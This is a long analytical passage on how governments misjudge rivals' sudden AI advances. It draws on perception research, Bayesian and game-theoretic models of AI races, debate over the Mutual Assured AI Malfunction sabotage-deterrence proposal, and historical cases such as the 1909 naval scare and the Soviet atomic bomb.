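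An AI analyst therefore learns less from imagining a rival's motives than from finding out about its circumstances, such as how much its chips cost, who was competing with it, and when it made its main decisions. These facts could show that her picture of the rival was wrong, whereas imagining its motives may just reproduce that picture.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) shows that people within one government can judge the same rival from quite different evidence. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

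She tested three theories. The first is that observers judge intentions by actions that would be hard to fake, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. The second is that they judge intentions by changes in military strength. The third, her own, is that leaders and intelligence agencies each pay attention to the evidence that suits their habits and expertise.

Her own theory fitted best. Leaders relied heavily on their expectations and on vivid personal impressions, including the tone and manner of foreign leaders they had met. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about Soviet intentions. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances. Costly actions sometimes changed leaders' minds, but often didn't. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed the Soviet Union was expansionist after Gorbachev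 made major concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still considered it merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons, which they knew how to do. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs used the pace of German rearmament to estimate that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

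AI assessments could go wrong in the same way. An agency that can count chips will tend to infer a rival's purpose from its chips, while a president may judge it by how a foreign technology minister behaved at dinner. The agency could also reason in a circle by assuming that a secret programme exists, estimating how many hidden chips it would need, and later citing those chips as evidence of the programme.

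Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and all three of her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Her findings also count against the idea that leaders always assume the worst when a rival grows stronger, because civilian leaders did not treat the military build-up as their main evidence of the rival's long-term aims in any of the three cases.

### Whether expert teams do better

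Governments give these questions to committees of experienced people, but the members may not correct each other's tendency to see intention. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer and three colleagues, tested this tendency and other biases in three large group experiments. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones.

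In a later group experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and another team asked people to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. This could be a serious problem after an AI jump, because the first meeting happens when the evidence is weakest, before later releases can show whether the trend has broken.

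The participants might still differ from professionals, but probably by less than expected. Kertzer also compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each given to both political elites and the general public, and found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. But most such experiments are short, while a real intelligence team can spend months on a question, request more evidence and bring in people who disagree.

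Professional experience can even increase suspicion. Jervis described an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The pictures had no correct interpretation, so neither group could be judged more accurate. National strength may not reassure people either. Pomeroy found in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling their state is powerful makes people rely more on gut feelings and see greater threats. The country that leads in AI may therefore be more easily alarmed by a rival's progress than its position justifies.

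Expert communities can also discourage doubt. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a noticeable range of opinions, contrary to fears of a rigid consensus. But many participants perceived groupthink or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If people who suspect an ordinary explanation keep quiet, a committee can look more certain than its members are.

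### When suspicion is reasonable

Observers also miss real plans. In April 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway but concluded they were trying to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. Germany was in fact about to invade Norway. The ships' early course fitted both explanations. Jervis used the case to illustrate his fourteenth hypothesis, that people overlook how well their evidence fits other views.

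American intelligence failed to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, even though India's new government had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to its arsenal. Heuer thought analysts had dismissed the promise as campaign talk because they overestimated the power of American sanctions and diplomacy. Someone watching a rival AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that export controls on chips had made the rival's published plans unrealistic.

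Secrecy makes a real plan harder to rule out. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret state programme, and she searches for traces of one but finds none. If her search had a 90% chance of detecting a real programme, her estimate should fall to about 2%. If the rival hides its work so well that her search had only a 20% chance of detecting it, her estimate should fall only to about 17%, and she can reasonably remain suspicious.

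Secrecy isn't strong evidence of a hostile plan, since ordinary companies also hide their methods from competitors. High stakes aren't strong evidence of one either. Heuer warned that people easily remember deceptions before great battles but seldom count the important cases without deception, or ask how common deception is when little is at stake.

Jervis doubted that governments would always gain by correcting their tendency to see hostility, because one mistake may be much more harmful than the other. If trusting a hostile rival would do ten times as much harm as preparing needlessly against a harmless one, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility is above 1 in 11. A government that puts the chance at 10% could then sensibly strengthen its cyber defences, but it would still be wrong to tell its citizens that the rival was probably preparing an attack.

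### Several teams read as one programme

In Velmark, an invented country, a doctoral student publishes a better way of filtering training text in February. In April a cloud company with empty data centres halves its chip rental prices to pay its debts. In June an engineer at one AI laboratory fixes a fault that was spoiling long training runs. In July the science minister, who has heard of none of this, announces a "national AI mission" funded mostly from existing budgets.

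In September three laboratories release models within three weeks, each about five points above forecast. Nobody coordinated the work. All three used the student's filter and rented the cheap chips, and the second and third hurried their releases so the first wouldn't take their customers.

An intelligence analyst in a neighbouring country notices the dates first. Three releases in three weeks look like more than coincidence, and the minister seems to have arranged them. A student's filter and one repaired fault seem too small to explain such large gains, so she looks for a larger cause and suspects a secret state programme. She interprets the cheap chips as a subsidy, although she attributed a similar price cut by a company in her own country to competition.

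The new models are especially good at finding weaknesses in software, because the student's filter happened to work best on computer code. The analyst is worried about her government's networks, so she concludes that Velmark built the models to attack them. Her agency calculates that the supposed programme would need more chips than Velmark is known to have, and reports that Velmark is probably hiding some. Velmark's science minister was evasive when he met her prime minister in August because he didn't know what the laboratories were doing, but the prime minister takes his evasiveness as a reason to believe the report.

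The analyst could have caught part of the mistake by checking whether her pieces of evidence were independent. Suppose she began with odds of 1 to 9 that the state had directed the work. She then judged that the speech, the price cut, the cluster of releases and the shared skill at hacking were each twice as likely if the state had directed the work as if it hadn't. Multiplying the four ratios gives 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%.

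But the cheap chips and the published filter would probably have produced the cluster of releases and the shared skill at hacking without state help. Once she allows for this, only the speech and the price cut are still evidence for a state programme, and the odds of one are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the cloud company's accounts then show that it cut prices to pay its lenders, the price cut no longer counts as evidence either, and the probability falls to about 18%.

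## What acting on suspicion leads to

The prime minister of Velmark's neighbour has a report that Velmark is probably running a secret AI programme. He has to respond before anyone can check it, and if the report is wrong, his response could start a race with a country that was not racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this could happen.

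### The race game

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI programme or race, spending whatever it takes to get ahead. The neighbour values the four possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | Velmark restrains | Velmark races |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Neighbour races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome because racing is expensive and dangerous, and the worst is to show restraint while the rival races. If *p* is the probability that Velmark shows restraint, the neighbour can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

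The prime minister is 75% confident that Velmark will restrain itself. Restraint then has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so he chooses restraint. When Velmark's laboratories release their models, his advisers judge such a jump in capability to be twice as likely from a racing country as from a restrained one. This lowers the odds that Velmark is restrained from 3:1 to 3:2, or 60%. Restraint now has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so his country starts to race.

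If the advisers had attributed the jump to an accumulated trend, they would have thought it equally likely whether or not Velmark was racing. The likelihood ratio would have been 1, so the prime minister would have stayed 75% confident that Velmark was racing, and he would have changed nothing.

How easily a jump tips an observer into racing depends on the payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use a general version of this game. Mutual restraint has a payoff of 1, mutual racing 0, and racing against a restrained rival *g*, while restraint against a racer brings a loss of *l*. Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is above *l*/(1 + *l* − *g*). The neighbour's game has the same structure, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1.

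In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a version of this choice in which suspicion is much less likely to lead to racing. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, could bring war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country. In their illustration, a government gets 10 if both sides restrain themselves, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, it should restrain itself whenever it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. If it initially put that chance at 75%, it would race only after seeing evidence at least 24 times as likely if the rival were racing as if the rival were restraining itself.

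Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, since each side wants to restrain itself if the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the neighbour valued racing against a restrained Velmark at 5 instead of 3, it would race at any level of confidence, and the cause of the jump would not affect its choice. How the neighbour reads a jump matters in this game only if both sides prefer mutual restraint.

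### How the response looks to the rival

Velmark's government had no secret programme and does not know that its neighbour suspects one. It sees the neighbour double its spending on chips and bring its best researchers under military control. If its payoffs are the same, it gets 0 by holding back while the neighbour races and 2 by racing, so it races too. Each country now gets 2 instead of 4. The analyst who wrongly reported a secret state programme soon finds a real one and takes it as proof that the report was right.

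Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can produce this result. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's aims or strength. Misperception is misreading its actions, as the neighbour did. Misunderstanding is not knowing what the other side has seen or how much it trusts you. Velmark misunderstands its neighbour because it does not know that the neighbour mistook its laboratories' releases for a state programme. If it knew, it would still have to protect itself, but it could also try to end the race by explaining where the gains came from.

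Neither government has to be biased for this to happen. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Andrew Kydd showed that an arms build-up can rationally make other states more afraid, because aggressive states are more likely to build. He also found that weak states, and states that would suffer especially badly from an arms race or war, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. This suggests that a country that leads in AI and can easily afford a race may do less to reassure its rivals.

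Kydd later concluded that such tragic spirals between peaceful states were probably a small share of conflicts, especially when states have good information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree because states interact repeatedly. In their model, a single misperception can start a long conflict, and these conflicts can remain common even when misperceptions are very rare.

Suppose two countries release 20 important models a year between them, and each release has a 1% chance of starting a race by mistake. They will go five years on average before a race starts. If each race lasts ten years, they will spend two thirds of their time racing, even though observers read 99% of releases correctly.

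### How small doubts spread

A government may also race because it fears its rival will race out of fear. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström examined this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, almost every government prefers that neither side arm, but each has a small chance of being the type that always arms. Governments also differ in how much reassurance they need, and each knows only its own type. They found conditions in which an arms race is certain even though both sides are almost certainly peaceful.

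A simple example shows how. Suppose a rival could be any of the following types, and each type knows these percentages:

| Share of possible governments | Chance of restraint they require | Highest chance they can expect | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is enough | – | Race |
| 15% | Above 90% | 90% | Race |
| 20% | Above 80% | 75% | Race |
| 25% | Above 67% | 55% | Race |
| 30% | Above 50% | 30% | Race |

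The first group always races, so nobody can expect restraint more than 90% of the time. That isn't enough for the second group, so it races too, which lowers the highest possible chance of restraint to 75%. Each group that gives up restraint leads the next to do the same, including the 30% that would have held back at slightly better than even odds.

If only 5% always raced and 35% were in the most trusting group, the second group could expect restraint up to 95% of the time, so it and everyone after it could safely hold back. A capability jump that raises the estimated share of committed racers from 5% to 10% can therefore change the outcome from almost universal restraint to a certain race.

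Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the chance of a committed racer is small enough, governments can make an arms race very unlikely by talking before they decide, even though talking requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Private messages between the two prime ministers might therefore have been useful before either country began to spend.

### When restraint invites an aggressor

The neighbour's mistake fits what Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), called the spiral model, in which two frightened sides escalate a security dilemma. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival wants to expand, treats restraint as weakness, and backs down only if it meets firm resistance. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later attributed the First World War to a spiral in which each side interpreted the other's arms purchases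 as hostile. British policy towards Germany in the 1930s failed because Germany did want to expand and treated Britain's restraint as weakness.

The two models recommend opposite policies because they make opposite predictions about the rival's response. Using the payoffs from the race game, suppose the rival would respond as follows:

| Rival | Restrains if the observer restrains | Restrains if the observer races | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
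|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 90% | 10% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Aggressive | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 2.8 |

With these numbers, an observer should show restraint if she is at least 57% sure that the rival is frightened rather than aggressive. Even proof that the rival planned its push would not show which it is, because frightened and aggressive governments both have reasons to push.

The rival's next move can be just as ambiguous. If the rival speeds up after the observer starts racing, an observer who believes the spiral model will conclude that she frightened it, while one who believes the deterrence model will conclude that she wasn't firm enough.

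Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* also formalizes the deterrence model, in which arms races arise when two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to sustain higher military spending. The model supports the hawks' complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when states most need it. If the neighbour really wanted to dominate Velmark and thought Velmark's laboratories were nearly bankrupt, explanations about training data would not persuade it to stop.

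#### Testing the rival with a small step

A government that can't tell which kind of rival it faces can try limited cooperation first. Kydd developed this idea in later work, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. The players meet twice, with higher stakes the second time. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 for exploiting the other's cooperation. For a hostile player, these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if exploited and gets nothing if neither player cooperates.

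The first round has to matter enough that a hostile player won't cooperate just to cheat in the second, but not so much that a frightened benign player won't risk cooperating. With these payoffs, if each player sees a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round should be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If each sees only a 10% chance, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%. In theory a suitable first step always exists, but it gets smaller and harder to choose as trust falls.

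The experiment supported the basic idea, since players learned most from cooperation when the stakes were intermediate. But benign players cooperated much less often, and low initial trust did more damage, than Kydd's theory predicted. After a frightening jump, two AI powers might therefore need to start with a small step, such as briefly delaying one training run, and should not expect a single gesture to restore trust.

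### How sure to be before acting

A government rarely has to choose only between restraint and a race. It can protect its networks, match the rival's spending, impose sanctions or attack, and each action requires a different level of confidence. Let *P* be the probability that the rival has made a hostile push. Let *F* be the cost of acting wrongly against a harmless rival, and *M* the cost of wrongly waiting when the rival is hostile. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *PM*. Acting is better if:

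*P* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose the neighbour's advisers think there is a 10% chance that Velmark has made a hostile push. They estimate the costs of three responses, in billions of dollars:

| Response | Cost if Velmark is harmless (*F*) | Harm the response would prevent if Velmark is hostile (*M*) | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure government networks | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Match the supposed programme | 20 | 100 | 17% |
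| Sabotage Velmark's data centres | 300 | 100 | 75% |

If the probability of a hostile push is 10%, the neighbour should secure its networks and do nothing else. If its advisers then judge the jump to be twice as likely with a hostile push as without one, the probability rises to 18%, just enough to justify a matching programme. To justify sabotage, they would need evidence at least 27 times as likely with a hostile push.

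*F* has to include the cost of the rival's response. A cabinet that counts only the price of its own chips might put the cost of a matching programme at 5 billion instead of 20. The required probability would then fall below 5%, and the government would start a race because it had left the rival's response out of its estimate.

The formula also compares acting now with never acting. Suppose the neighbour sees an 18% chance that Velmark is hostile and could instead wait three months for better evidence. If Velmark is hostile, the delay costs 15 billion, but the matching programme still works afterwards. The new evidence would reveal a hostile push 80% of the time and wrongly indicate one 10% of the time. Waiting would then cost about 7.5 billion on average, compared with 16.4 billion for matching immediately and 18.2 billion for never matching. Waiting is a poor choice only if the delay does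 much more damage, for example because the rival's AI would soon be able to defeat any response.

No government can estimate these harms precisely, especially the harm of losing an AI race, which has no precedent. But ministers who attempt the calculation have to defend each number. If one favours sabotage, the others can ask whether he has unusually strong evidence of hostility or is assuming that an attack would have few consequences.

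### Attacks on programmes that may not exist

A rival's secrecy makes the threshold more dangerous, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They studied states that try to shift the balance of power through military investments, such as nuclear weapons programmes. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state might be able to hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

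A simplified version uses the same *F* and *M*. If the suspected state never had a secret programme, its rival would never attack, so the state would be tempted to start one. If it always had one, the rival would always attack, so the programme would be pointless. In equilibrium, the state has a programme with probability *F*/(*F* + *M*), which makes the rival indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

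If an attacker loses 100 from a needless attack and 300 from an undetected programme, the probability that its target has a programme is 25%, so three quarters of attacks will hit states that have none. If better weapons reduce the loss from a needless attack to 30, the probability falls to 9%, and 91% of attacks will hit states with no programme. Using a fuller model, Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely it is that their targets are not arming. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

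An attacker that thinks a cyberattack could quietly ruin an AI training run without killing anyone may act on much weaker evidence than it would need for an air strike.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may fail to stop a programme. The two leading AI countries also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take the risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. A state could misread a sudden capability jump as such a sign.

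They also doubt that China is racing the United States towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. But they worry that it may feel forced to race if Americans keep describing the situation as a race. This puts China in the same position as Velmark in the race game.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

Better information would prevent the neighbour's mistake, but it can make other races more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build a transformative AI first. Each team has a level of skill and decides how many precautions to take. Full precautions prevent a disaster but reduce a team's speed by one unit. If the winning team takes no precautions, disaster is certain. A team's enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much worse it considers a rival's safe victory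 than its own.

When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by skipping enough precautions to overtake it. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 units ahead has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, while one that is 0.2 units ahead has a 20% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, a 0.2-unit lead gives a 40% chance.

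Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to skip safety precautions, while a team that doesn't know may keep some of them.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Learning a rival's capability reduces the risk of disaster if the two sides turn out to be far apart, and increases it if they turn out to be close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An observer who exaggerates a rival's jump may therefore make her country cut corners for no reason if it was well ahead, or make the race look already lost if the two countries were level.

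In these two models, a team that is hopelessly behind has little reason to take risks. People may react differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind made development less safe. A large gap can also tempt the weaker side to attack before the stronger one finishes, a possibility neither model includes.

Information about whether a rival has stopped is more clearly useful than information about how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose technology could cause a disaster for everyone. When that risk is high compared with their profits, each firm would stop if it knew the others had stopped. If they can monitor each other only imperfectly, they fall into a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give up first.

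In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what this means for policy. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period in which nobody knows who is capable of what, so faster progress that rivals can observe might be safer. Brundage thinks the speed is dangerous because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The race game supports Kreps on the value of seeing what a rival is doing, but the models of safety support Brundage when the race is close, because a clearer view of the competition can then make everyone more reckless.

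### Deterring a bid for AI dominance with sabotage

One prominent proposal would make judging rivals' progress a matter of military policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate or destroy it, and that countries would sabotage such a project first. Because everyone can expect this, they argue, nobody should be able to make a successful bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

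They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think data centres would be hard to protect. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep sabotage from growing into a war, they want countries to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

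Under the proposal, a country should expect an attack if any rival thinks its project is an unacceptable risk, whether or not the rival is right. Suppose five rivals watch a harmless capability jump, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is about 23%.

Sabotage would also mean that governments had to interpret sudden failures as well as sudden jumps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes covert attacks easier to hide. For the same reason, a developer whose run fails by accident may suspect a rival of sabotage.

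#### The problem of seeing a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold made the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough to know when to intervene. An American agency might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, even though China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

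Arnold identifies four problems with monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can produce a leap with much less equipment. Progress may come too quickly for spies to report it in time. The work may be spread across many laboratories in different places. And spying to watch a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so it can worsen the conflict.

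He also describes how the threat could bring about the attack it is meant to prevent. A country that thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence will expect sabotage, so it may attack first. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to attack even earlier.

Other critics doubt that countries could agree on what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. MIRI is a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

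According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), laboratories would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists, but not enough to stop foreign governments from watching and sabotaging the laboratories. A laboratory can't easily aim for that middle level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if a laboratory protects itself better, rivals could eventually be left with only the threat of a missile attack, which would be far more dangerous.

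#### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's objection and the reply, and directs the organisation that funds it. He and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, so countries would be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine. In their view, an agreed ladder, regular talks and inspections would at least give countries steps to take before resorting to war.

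They also propose a red line at AI research that runs without people, where a huge number of AIs design their own successors. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, so rivals could still intervene. They don't think the line has to be exact. The United States, for example, has hinted that it might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It hasn't said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested it.

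The reply argues convincingly that Arnold's problem would remain if governments dropped deterrence, since a frightened government could still misread a jump and attack. But that doesn't show that threatening sabotage makes misreadings less likely. A developer that expects sabotage has more reason to hide its data centres, disguise its progress and delay its releases, all of which make its later jumps look larger and more sudden. Inspections could offset this, but only if countries accept them before the threats make everyone more secretive.

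It is also hard to tell how close a developer is to the red line, because automation of research is a matter of degree and even well-informed people describe it differently. For example, a foreign agency could have cited Google DeepMind's October safety report as evidence that the company was far from the line, and its chief's later interview as evidence that it was getting close.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a country hardens its projects against attack and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. The hardening alone is weak evidence. Suppose that, when threatened with attack, 90% of countries that seek dominance would protect their data centres, and so would 70% of those that are only frightened. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a rival that put the chance of hostility at 10% should raise it only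 to 12.5%. Refusing to negotiate would be stronger evidence, but a country that fears sabotage may also refuse inspections because they would show its rivals where to strike.

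## How rivals' advances were read before AI

Governments misjudged rivals' sudden advances long before AI, overestimating some and underestimating others. In several famous cases, historians can now compare the forecasts with what the rival built.

### The British naval scare of 1909

In 1908 Britain and Germany were competing to build dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany published its building programme as a law, so the British knew it meant to order four large ships a year. In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two contracts that were not due until April 1909. Britain's naval attaché confirmed the story and added that shipyards were collecting material. Trevor Dawson, an arms executive who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, could not get into one yard in Danzig, so he walked out onto the ice in front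 of it and saw that work on a battleship had begun.

The Admiralty concluded that Germany was secretly building faster to overtake Britain before it could respond. The British had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 under its published programme. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 British ships. Each additional four ships meant that Germany had completed another year's programme early. The British government ordered eight dreadnoughts, up from two the year before.

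Germany had ten in the spring of 1912, or nine without the *Blücher*, a hybrid that the two navies classified differently, so even the forecast of 13 was too high. Sondhaus's list of ships in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* shows that Germany completed the first of its four 1909 ships in May 1912. It also shows that the last four of Britain's eight came too late for the danger they were meant to counter, since the first of them was not ready until April 1912.

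Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, said in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts early to get a better price, and that one of the shipyards had started work to avoid dismissing its workmen. A government hiding an acceleration might have said the same, but neither ship entered service early. The Admiralty had probably heard this explanation before the scare began. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later wrote that he had told Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, in August 1908 that the Germans were starting early almost entirely for business reasons. Ten days after they met, Fisher mentioned "slackness of work in German dockyards" in a letter.

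Seligmann concludes that the Admiralty had accurate intelligence about the contracts but drew the wrong conclusions from it. British attachés had toured impressive German shipyards and gun factories, but knew much less about the German navy's habit of changing designs during construction or the monopoly that delivered its armour late. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, while Britain's director of naval intelligence thought they could do it in little more than two years.

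Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the threat to get money. Seligmann finds the same alarm in private letters and internal documents, where the navy had nobody to persuade. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge, opposed high naval spending when he took the job and risked his career by changing his position. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes a wider dispute, in which revisionist historians doubt that German shipbuilding drove British naval policy at all.

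Tirpitz made the misreading worse. He did not formally deny the acceleration until Parliament was already debating the ships, and Germany turned down a British proposal for mutual inspections. Sondhaus thinks he wanted to hide the quality of his designs, not the number of ships. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Germans in turn feared an imminent British attack.

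The British still had reason to worry about German intentions. Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain accept Germany as a world power, and he had been building towards it for a decade under published laws. But the British had misread two early contracts as a sudden change in the pace of this planned buildup.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the best-known correct inference of a secret programme from a gap in scientific journals. In 1940 he and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he visited the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission by anyone in the West. The leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded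 that they were working in secret on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

He was right. Britain had been studying a bomb since 1940, and the previous winter the United States had committed itself to trying to build one. His evidence was good because the innocent explanations fitted it poorly. Scientists who lose interest in a subject usually drift away over several years, but these had gone silent when excitement was at its highest. War work on radar could explain some of the absences. Suppose such a complete silence had an 80% chance with a secret project and a 20% chance without one. The likelihood ratio would be 4, which would raise the probability of a secret project from 50% to 80%.

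However, physicists in the United States had agreed in 1940, before the big project began, to hold back papers on fission so that Germany couldn't use them. Their government was then spending very little on the subject. If Flyorov had gone to the library a year earlier, he might have found much the same gap and inferred a large programme that did not yet exist.

Historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb. Stalin's government approved a small project that September. Flyorov had correctly inferred a planned push, but he couldn't have learned from the silence whom the bomb was for. Its makers were Soviet allies who feared that Germany would build one first. Papers that American investigators captured in Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that they had misread their own rival, which was nowhere near a bomb.

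### The Soviet bomb of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust, which scientists traced to a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August. In July the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. It repeated both dates in a memorandum three weeks after the test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore.

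President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. Days later, the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Soviets detailed information from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs.

Soviet records and memoirs later showed that the Soviet atomic bomb came from both a planned push and copying. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, which could demand almost unlimited labour and materials. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without espionage the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. They tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951, which supports his estimate.

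The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was four years too late. Holloway estimates that copying accounts for two or three of those years. The rest of the error came from underestimating how quickly a determined state could find uranium and build reactors. Americans who blamed the whole surprise on spies would have kept underestimating Soviet engineers. The programme's speed also revealed little about its purpose, because the Soviet government would have hurried whether it feared American bombs or wanted to dominate Europe.

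### The bomber gap

After 1949 the Americans tried to count the aircraft that could carry Soviet bombs to the United States. They first saw the Bison, a new heavy bomber, in 1954. At Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955, according to the usual account, ten Bisons flew over the crowd, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so that 18 aircraft looked like 28. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that in later explanations, a Soviet deception at this display was the immediate cause of the "bomber gap".

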